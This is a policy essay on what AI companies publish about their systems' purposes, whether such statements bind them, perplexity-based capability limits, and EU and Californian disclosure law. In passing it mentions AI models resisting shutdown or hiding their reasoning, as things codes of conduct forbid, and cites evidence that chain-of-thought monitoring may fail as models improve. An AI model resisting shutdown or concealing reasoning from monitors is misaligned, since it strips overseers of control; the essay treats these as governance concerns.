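# What AI companies should disclose about the purposes of their systems, and whether their mission statements constrain them

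## What AI companies publish about the purpose and limits of their systems

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish statements of what their systems are for and what they will not let those systems do. These range from one sentence on a website to rulebooks of dozens of pages, and they differ in whom they address and whether anyone can enforce them. The most commonly stated purpose is to benefit humanity. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared the statements of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and found their aspirations "remarkably similar", although their legal structures are quite different. Lévesque concludes that all three put money first when it conflicts with their mission. In *Beyond Statements*, Menter (2026) views Anthropic, at least, more favourably and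 thinks its corporate structure helps explain why it could refuse a demand from the Pentagon early in 2026.

Judging between those two views requires knowing which text is at issue and what would count as a text changing a decision.

### Six kinds of document

The shortest statement of purpose an AI company publishes is its mission statement, which says what the company exists to do. Google DeepMind's reads, "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity." OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that the mission of Microsoft's superintelligence team is to build "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control". A company can usually reword its mission at will, and OpenAI has done so more than once (Fortune,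 2026). Google featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the motto had no legal force (Ortutay, 2026).

Published principles are general rules that a company says will guide its decisions. Microsoft has six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The list does not show which products Microsoft would decline to sell. The company says it applies the principles through its Responsible AI Standard, so readers would have to look there for a way to tell whether a principle had been breached.

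A usage policy addresses customers. Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, for example, sets requirements that every customer of its AI services must meet "in good faith". Only the customer can break these rules, and the company enforces them.

The titles of these documents are a poor guide to what they cover. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company released for public comment in September 2026, has nearly the same name as the customer rules but applies to Microsoft's own models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft meant to guide the development of those models from 2027. The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The document is therefore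 a model specification, a published description of how a company wants its AI model to behave and whose instructions the model should follow. (The model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT.) Anthropic calls its own specification a constitution.

A safety framework is a company's plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach this threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Because the framework ties the company's duties to a measured ability,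 an outsider can at least ask whether the company took the measurement and then did what the framework required.

The last of these statements is the purpose clause in a corporate charter, the founding document that a company files with the state. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, tells investors that the company must therefore balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The clause is worded hardly more exactly than Google DeepMind's mission statement, but it differs in its legal standing.

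### OpenAI's Model Spec, and whom it binds

Of the six, the model specification is the newest and the easiest to misread, because much of it looks like promises by the company. OpenAI's version, the Model Spec, dates from 2024. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that the model should understand what people are trying to achieve and help them achieve it, even where the literal instruction falls short. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

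Values like these constantly conflict, so OpenAI relies mostly on what it calls the chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build products on the model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within the limits that remain. Every rule and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. OpenAI's March essay *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. A hard rule that no user or developer can override forbids helping a user make a bomb. But the model should generally mock a user who asks it to, because the rule against abuse is only a default, which the user's request outranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are still defaults after the October rewrite.

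OpenAI's rewrite of its Model Spec changed less than the new headings suggest. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds the "red line" principles untouched and the chain of command essentially the same. Some smaller changes matter, however. OpenAI moved the rule on controlling the side effects of the model's actions from the highest authority level down to one that users can override, and it added a section requiring the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI also cut back the guidance telling the model to love humanity, which once had its own section.

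"Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal", the company wrote in March, adding that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. Its reason is that training a model to obey only the instructions it judged good for society would make OpenAI the arbiter of morality for everyone who used the model. In one of its worked examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model is supposed to write the plan, and an answer that dwells on the need to justify the venture ethically counts as a violation.

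OpenAI's Model Spec contains several hundred instructions about how its models should behave. Whether a model follows them does not show whether the company follows its mission. Finding what binds the company requires looking for statements about its own conduct, and the Spec includes a few. OpenAI undertakes never to use system messages (hidden instructions that come before a conversation) to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also states that it does not intend to optimise answers for revenue, or for time on the site that does not benefit users.

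OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training lags behind the text, which the company usually writes up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and models sometimes learn things that nobody meant to teach them. OpenAI calls the second kind of mismatch a serious bug. A breach of the promise about system messages would not be a bug, because someone at the company would have to write the message.

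### Four questions to put to any statement

Whatever the kind of document, four questions help to show how much a sentence in it rules out:

1. What would count as breaking it?
2. Who could see the breach?
3. Who may change the text?
4. What follows a breach?

A mission to "benefit humanity" doesn't specify how to weigh benefits to some people against harms to others, or over how many years. If a company releases a model that speeds up the search for new medicines but also puts a million people out of work, whether it has kept its word depends on those choices. The mission also doesn't determine when to release a powerful model. Executives could sincerely argue for releasing it quickly, because humanity does better if a careful company gets there first, or for holding it back, because humanity does better with more time for testing. The mission would plainly prohibit only gross misconduct,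 such as knowingly arming a group bent on mass murder, which companies don't need a mission statement to rule out.

Anthropic's clause adds the word "long-term", which further delays the point at which anyone can judge whether the company has fulfilled it. Experts told Ortutay that the company's arrangements leave it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that OpenAI define in its corporate charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. Until a company does something similar, there is no standard for detecting or punishing a breach.

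A company might publish a ban on one use, such as "We will not sell face recognition to police forces." Signing a single contract with a police force would break it. Employees and the police would know, and a journalist who reads public purchasing records might find out. But like a mission statement, a ban that appears only on a web page is easy to delete, and the penalty for breaking it is bad publicity unless the company has also written it into a contract.

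Even a precise limit can be hard for outsiders to monitor. In the dispute that Menter describes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew the line at autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Those terms are far more definite than "harm to humanity", though people could still argue over when a weapon becomes autonomous. But a breach would happen inside a military organisation, where hardly any outsider could detect it.

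Across the six kinds, the text that is hardest to change tends to be the vaguest, while the most exact text tends to be the one the company can rewrite by itself. A purpose clause is backed by company law and takes a formal amendment to change. Anthropic has still changed its own. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter spoke of the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", wording that later versions replaced. The Preparedness Framework is among the more exact texts, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting it in August 2026, when Astra neared the Critical threshold. A rewrite can tighten a rule as well as loosen it, but the company that must obey the framework decides which.

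Outsiders sometimes have a say in the text too. In October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) secured OpenAI's agreement that its for-profit company would have the same mission as its nonprofit. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a set of principles that is not part of its corporate charter. The agreement partly answers the question of who may change the text, but it does not clarify what "benefits all of humanity" means.

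### Constraint, consistency and revision

A statement constrains a company when the company makes a different decision than it would have made without the statement. Constraint is hard to prove because that other decision was never made. Two other things look much like constraint from outside the company.

Suppose the invented ban applies to a fictional company, Larkfield. Larkfield has face-recognition software ready to ship, a police force offers $40 million for it, and the sales staff want the deal. The ban constrains Larkfield if the directors turn down the offer because of it, when they would otherwise have approved the deal.

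Suppose instead that Larkfield makes translation software and has never considered building anything that uses a camera. Its behavior is consistent with its ban, but the ban has no effect, because the company would have acted the same way without it.

Or suppose Larkfield uses revision, changing the text to fit its conduct. It narrows its ban to cover only "unsupervised" police use, then signs the police contract a week later. Anyone who checks its conduct against the current web page will find no violation.

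Whether a company kept a promise therefore doesn't prove whether the promise constrained it. Suppose Larkfield promised three months of safety tests and stopped after one, but would have done none without the promise. It broke its word, but the promise still led it to do more testing. A promise can also constrain a company without leaving a record. Sales staff who know about the ban may never bring the police contract to the directors, so there is no refusal to find.

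Cases where keeping a promise hurts the company are the most likely to show whether the promise constrains it or merely matches what it would have done anyway. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made much the same point to Ortutay about Anthropic, saying the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly". A refusal that loses money is still not conclusive, since the company may have feared a lawsuit or a staff revolt more than it valued its word. But it rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the company already wanted to do what it had promised.

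Revisions are easier to detect if someone has kept the old text. OpenAI argues that publishing rules limits change by forcing any change into the open, and this is partly true of the Model Spec. The company publishes dated versions and a log of changes, which allowed Mowshowitz to see that the rule on side effects had moved down a level. OpenAI also says that when training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, it may correct either the behaviour or the Spec. That is ordinary maintenance for a document that describes software, and sometimes the text is what was wrong. But if a company treated promises about its own conduct the same way, it could end any breach by rewriting the promise.

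## What companies should disclose, and the case for and against

### Who has asked for what

People who want an AI company to disclose its purpose may be asking what it trains its models to pursue, or why it wants powerful systems. Most disclosure proposals either cover the training goal or leave purpose out.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, an AI regulation bill that California's governor vetoed in the autumn of 2024, but they agreed about transparency. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), an essay for Time, they proposed that a company tell the public when one of its models first reaches a major new ability. The company would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, as OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing, and its safety cases, which are its arguments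 that a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They also proposed legal protection for employees who report extreme risks or lawbreaking.

Ball and Kokotajlo gave three reasons for publishing the training goal. First, users can then tell whether the company intended its model's behavior, and researchers can study behavior it didn't intend. Second, outsiders will find mistakes in the goal itself, much as they find flaws in open-source code. Third, and most important in their view, once AI is used throughout the economy and the government, people have a democratic right to know what principles companies train it to follow.

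Anthropic's own proposal is narrower and would not require companies to say why they are building their models. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) outlines a law that would require each of the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that it was following it, and publish a summary of its tests when it released a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic suggested a cutoff of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

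A developer raised that question most directly. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) complained of people "endlessly debating capabilities or timing" and wanted them to think about what the technology is for and what its limits should be. By superintelligence he meant AI that goes far beyond human performance. Two weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had published a Statement on Superintelligence that went much further. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed its own limits, which companies could raise over time.

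### The argument and its premises

The case for disclosing purpose rests on four premises:

1. Developers choose what their systems are for.
2. People outside the company bear much of the result.
3. Those people can't work out the purpose by examining the product.
4. If the company discloses the purpose, they can object to it and hold the company to it.

AI developers decide how capable to make a general-purpose model, what to reward in training, and which customers to turn away, and they could publish those decisions. The usual objection to the claim that they also choose the model's purpose is that it doesn't have one, because users decide whether it drafts a will or debugs a video game. This is a good reason not to demand a purpose in one sentence, but developers could still disclose the choices they make themselves. A power company similarly chooses the voltage and tells customers what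 it is, even though it doesn't control what they plug in.

Developers also don't fully control how their systems turn out. Ball and Kokotajlo point out that companies train neural networks rather than program them, and that surprises are likely. A published training goal therefore describes only what the company was trying to make. It is still useful because outsiders need it to tell whether the company intended a given behavior.

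The share of the consequences that falls on outsiders depends on how powerful AI systems become. In 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo found that forecasters' expectations ranged from another word processor to a new species more capable than humans. The public didn't need a statement of purpose from companies that made word processors, but OpenAI's Astra, which has Critical-level hacking ability, is far more powerful than a word processor. The premise that outsiders bear the consequences is strongest for the few companies building such models, which is a reason to exempt small developers, as Anthropic proposed.

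If outsiders bear the results, perhaps they should choose the purpose instead of reading about it. The signers of the October 2025 statement wanted public support before anyone built superintelligence. OpenAI took a similar view of lesser decisions in 2023. It wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide on the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a way for them to do so. Ball and Kokotajlo answer that the public can't deliberate about systems when it has no idea what companies are building, so disclosure has to come first. They are right about the order, but disclosure doesn't give the public a way to refuse. A company could publish its purpose, hear few objections because few people read it, and treat the silence as consent.

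Outsiders can't always work out a system's purpose from its behaviour. Suppose a chatbot keeps recommending its maker's own cloud service. The company may have trained it to do so, or it may have picked up the habit from its training data, and the answers would look the same either way. OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to optimise answers for revenue, so a user who saw ChatGPT do this would know that something had gone wrong. Outside testers can learn a lot about what a released model is able to do, so they depend on disclosure less for its abilities than for its goals. They depend on it most for models that a company keeps to itself. Ball and Kokotajlo thought that companies could build world-changing systems more or less in secret, and that the situation in 2024 was closer to this than they would have liked.

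### Secrets, vagueness and rivals

The remaining premise, that disclosure lets outsiders object and hold the company to account, attracts the most practical objections. One objection is that a company's plans are trade secrets. Some are, but a company can usually state a goal without revealing its method. Ball and Kokotajlo propose that a company report that its model has reached a new ability without explaining how. A government institute could even announce this without naming the company.

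Stating a goal or an ability can still help competitors by showing them how far behind they are. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) accepted that drawback when he published the company's internal measurements of its models' progress. He judged that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed it. News of impressive abilities may also attract investment and speed up the whole field. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* accepts this possibility but concludes that sharing such information significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI. That conclusion concerns existing systems, though, and announcing a plan for a much stronger one might do more to provoke rivals.

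Disclosure may also reward vague wording. If the law punishes a company only for lying about whether it follows its own framework, a company takes on almost no legal risk by promising to "act responsibly" instead of setting exact limits, because hardly any conduct could contradict that promise. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by writing the questions companies must answer, which would at least make vague answers easy to notice. They could also require evidence of what companies have done, in addition to their promises.

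*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that each AI company should publish a risk report containing all the significant evidence about whether its AI might cause a catastrophe. The report would cover broken commitments, security incidents, misbehaviour by models, and employees' own views of the danger. Redwood Research considers current safety policies so weak and vague that checking whether companies comply with them isn't enough. It prefers risk reports to safety cases because researchers who write a safety case start from the position that the model is safe and try to support it. It thinks the company would very likely carry on even if they couldn't find good arguments.

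The main argument for safety cases is that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, because evidence will be scarce and the company controls most of it. The same facts could make a pause sound sensible if the public hears that a company can't show its model is safe, or make going ahead sound sensible if it hears that there is no compelling evidence of danger. Redwood Research agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that a poor safety case would alarm anyone enough to force a company to stop. Redwood would let companies include safety cases in their risk reports for others to criticise.

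A commenter on the proposal doubted that calling the document a risk report would do much to make employees write about extreme dangers. The outside reviewers in Redwood Research's plan probably matter more than the name. They would have no financial ties to the company and could request more information. They would check the company's redactions against a published policy and say publicly whether the missing parts were important. The same procedure would suit a disclosure of purpose that contained real trade secrets.

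Another objection is that a company that limits itself will lose to rivals that don't. Suleyman calls this a collective action problem, since less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. OpenAI argues for shared rules on the same grounds, and it told readers that its September 2026 pause in training came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Competition plainly puts companies that hold back at a disadvantage, but it doesn't always stop them from doing so. Anthropic's chief executive said in November that the company was delaying the training of its next models by at least six weeks, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

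But this is mainly an objection to limits, and a company can disclose its purpose without accepting limits. It could announce that it means to build the most capable system it can and will not stop for any reason. It could also say that it will stop at a certain point if four named competitors do the same, an offer that works only if those competitors know about it.

One company's disclosure can also prompt another's. After Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic to publish its own. Anthropic did so on 4 December, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that he was "responding in kind". Both companies already wanted to slow the race, so this exchange doesn't show that a less willing company would have done the same.

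### Six questions for a company

The argument supports asking for particular choices and for the means of checking them. A useful disclosure would answer these questions:

1. How capable does the company want its systems to become, and where, if anywhere, does it plan to stop?
2. What uses is it building them for, and what uses will it refuse?
3. What does it train its models to pursue, and whose instructions prevail when they conflict?
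4. What would make it stop training a model, or withhold or withdraw one?
5. Who can change these answers, and how will outsiders find out?
6. How do the systems it uses internally differ from the ones it releases?

The questions about ability, uses and training goals cover what a developer decides even when its customers decide everything else. Outsiders need to know the stopping conditions because otherwise a company could call any result acceptable after the fact. They also need to know who can change the answers, because a company that can change them quietly hasn't committed to much. The question about internal systems covers those that outsiders cannot test.

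Companies already publish some of this. A model specification covers most of the question about training goals, a usage policy lists forbidden uses, and a safety framework gives some conditions for holding a model back. EU and Californian law require companies to answer parts of other questions. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises that OpenAI will explain when, how and why its principles change, but he doesn't promise anyone outside the company a say in those changes.

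An answer can be short and still give the event, the consequence and the person who decides. A company could write, "We will suspend training if a model copies itself to a computer we don't control, and our outside auditor must approve the restart."

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Suleyman's essay is a good test of the questions because he wrote it to explain what kind of superintelligence Microsoft should build. He only partly answers the question about ability. He wants systems that far exceed people in particular fields and rejects a system "designed to beat all humans at all tasks". His main example is medicine, where Microsoft's MAI-DxO system had solved 85% of very difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He puts the best human doctors at about 20%. However, he doesn't limit ability within a field or the number of fields, so Microsoft could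 add fields one at a time until it had built the general system he rejects.

Suleyman names three uses: medicine, clean energy, and a personal companion for everyone who wants one. He adds that there are many more. The companion doesn't fit well with the idea of specialised systems, because it would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, which is most of what they already use general chatbots for. Suleyman doesn't name any use that Microsoft would refuse, and he doesn't mention weapons or surveillance, the two subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

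On the training goal, he writes that the AI should be "subordinate" and "controllable" and always on humanity's side. But its instructions come from individual people, who disagree with each other. He also wants the companion to push back in the user's best interests, but he gives no rule for when it should resist a request. Nor does he explain whose wishes come first if Microsoft, a business customer and the customer's employee all want different things. Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct, published ten months later, covers model behaviour in much more detail.

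The essay is weakest on when to stop. Suleyman writes that Microsoft isn't building superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits", and that people should reject technology that fails to help humanity prosper. He asks who should judge whether it will do more good than harm, but doesn't answer. He also admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that a self-improving system is safe. Yet he ends by announcing that his team will build humanist superintelligence. He justifies this by arguing that specialised systems with little autonomy would be easier to control. That is plausible, but he doesn't say how much autonomy is too much.

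He doesn't discuss who could change this vision. About internal systems, readers learn only that MAI-DxO had not yet gone into production.

Suleyman's essay launches a research team, and he presents it as the start of a process, so it would be unfair to expect full disclosure. But he could have written that no Microsoft system would run for more than a day without a person's approval. That would have turned his "real restrictions on autonomy" into a stated limit that the company could be caught breaking. OpenAI uses similar language about serving humanity in *Built for broad benefit*, but adds that it wants to empower people broadly instead of concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals. This excludes slightly more, such as selling its best model to only one government, which would be hard to call broad.

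### Limits on ability and how to measure them

A company that wants to state how capable its systems may become needs a way to measure capability. Pachocki proposes perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better predictors have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call loss.

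Pachocki measured OpenAI's models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

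On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and they wanted companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argued, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

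In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That goes too far, because a limit that moves only when a company passes a test can still hold the company back. But someone has to set the test and judge whether the company has passed. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't propose a first threshold, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty. They also don't mention government, whereas Anthropic's chief executive had published detailed proposals for legislation hours earlier, according to Faisal. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September might offer a starting point. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

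Perplexity scores also aren't directly comparable between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, which other companies can't use. The lack of a common test set is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an outside organisation could fairly easily create one for everyone (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

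Everything that happens after pretraining is harder to deal with. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity because almost all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, that progress would hardly have slowed.

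In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a cap would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models (those whose weights anyone can download) with the same underlying perplexity, scores on a general index of AI ability still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially since a cap would push companies to put all their effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

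Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shares that worry. He is eager to work on shared measures and wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limits based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of gaming, in which a company builds a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Any test passage containing a Z would then give the model infinite perplexity, however capable it was. Auditors would catch this at once, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective for reasons that might be legitimate.

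They also worry about what happens when a cap ends. Companies would keep discovering better training methods while it was in force, and one that broke the agreement could use them all at once to catch up quickly. They still think a cap enforced by a reasonable outside body would be better than nothing, but they would prefer to limit progress in training methods as well.

Perplexity may suit OpenAI's proposal better than its critics suggest in one respect. The test for passing the first threshold is supposed to be whether people can still monitor what models are doing, which they now do partly by reading the reasoning that models write out. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out any reasoning. Perplexity could therefore give early warning that this kind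 of monitoring is about to fail, even though it is a poor guide to how capable the finished model will be.

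## What the law already requires companies to disclose

The European Union and California already require AI developers to write down what their systems are for, and similar duties start in New York on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly cover uses, meaning the tasks customers might give a system. Companies must publish some of this information, but for several of the more revealing details, they only have to tell regulators.

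### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. *Article 3* of the Act defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of that use. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. Regulators look for the intended purpose in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation, so a company that advertises its software for one use can't easily tell a regulator that it intended another.

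The AI Act's idea of intended purpose comes from product safety law, where the maker's description of a product helps decide which rules apply to it. The EU's rules on medical devices define the term in nearly the same words. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), a company complained that a competitor was selling equipment for recording brain activity that it had not certified as a medical device. The EU's Court of Justice held that such equipment counts as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose. If the maker had sold the same equipment to hospitals for diagnosing epilepsy, it would have needed the certificate.

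The AI Act works in a similar way. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). A system that its provider intends for a listed use is high-risk unless it qualifies for a narrow exception, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider must manage the system's risks, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also enter most Annex III systems in a public database, with a description of their intended purpose.

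None of those high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in other products, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body.

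### A chatbot that screens job applicants

A program that its maker advertises for ranking job applicants is easy to classify, because Annex III covers recruitment. A general chatbot does the same job if a personnel manager pastes in 200 CVs and asks for the ten best, and it could do the same harm, such as marking down applicants who took time off to raise children. But its maker has described it only as an assistant for all sorts of tasks.

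The Act mainly responds by shifting responsibility. A business that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists this among the changes that businesses must check for. The manager's employer might then have to document and assess a chatbot whose training data it has never seen. The original maker would normally have to help, unless it had clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. However, it is unclear whether typing a request into a chatbot changes the chatbot's intended purpose at all.

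Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that intended purpose "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems. Some providers were already excluding high-risk uses from their usage policies to reduce their exposure. The fuller text in CEE Legal Matters describes two readings of the law. Providers can argue that making a use possible is different from intending it, so most of the responsibility belongs to the customer. Regulators might reply that a provider whose usage policy mentions a high-risk use has acknowledged that use as part of the system's function.

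If regulators take the second view, chatbot makers will have a reason to disclose less. A policy that let customers screen applicants if a person reviewed every rejection would protect applicants better than saying nothing about screening, but it would also be evidence that the maker had such screening in mind. A flat ban would be legally safer, even if the maker knew that customers ignored it.

### What EU regulators and business customers receive

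The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models that such chatbots run on. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, whether or not a model has a single purpose. Annex XI lists what a provider must document and give on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The list includes the tasks the model is intended to perform, the kinds of system that others can build it into, and its usage policies. Annex XII requires providers to give much of the same information to businesses that build the model into their own products.

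Annex XI also requires the provider to explain its main design choices and what it designed the model to optimise for. This is close to the training goal that Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish. Annex XII has no such requirement, so regulators can obtain this explanation but business customers have no right to it. Neither annex requires publication. The Act does require providers to publish a summary of their training data, but that summary doesn't describe what the model is for.

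The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that providers can use to show they comply. Its Model Documentation Form marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or business customers. A company can link to its usage policy or say that it has none. The form suggests about 200 words on intended uses, and a company may list either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts. The form's examples include translation, data analysis, programming help and customer support, which a company could truthfully list for almost any chatbot. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing parts of the form but doesn't require it.

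For the most capable models, companies that sign the Code's safety chapter also agree to send the AI Office a report that includes a model specification. They publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks.

The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, although providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

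### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report on their websites whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Frontier developers are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

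The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every report to include seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. Large frontier developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their safety frameworks.

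SB 53 doesn't define intended uses or specify how much detail a company must give. An entry that read "writing, coding, research and analysis, for consumers and businesses" would probably be enough. Readers would learn which customers the company hopes to attract, but not whether it also plans to use the model to design its successor, or which of those uses it cared about most in training.

The entry on restrictions can be more useful, because a company may give its whole usage policy there, and readers can check a specific ban against any contracts that become public. But the company only has to report restrictions that apply generally, so it could quietly give one government agency looser terms without changing the published entry.

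The law is stricter about risk than about purpose. It forbids every frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and it forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements a company makes reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The ban doesn't mention intended uses. A large developer that left them out of a report could face a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document. One that described them misleadingly would be harder to penalize without general consumer law.

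Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. A smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would break the law but face no fine under it.

SB 53 sets stronger requirements for safety frameworks. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, and can now face a financial penalty for breaking it. The developer can still change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets no minimum standard for the justification. A company could therefore loosen a rule, cite pressure from competitors,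 and comply with the looser version, though outsiders would at least know about the change.

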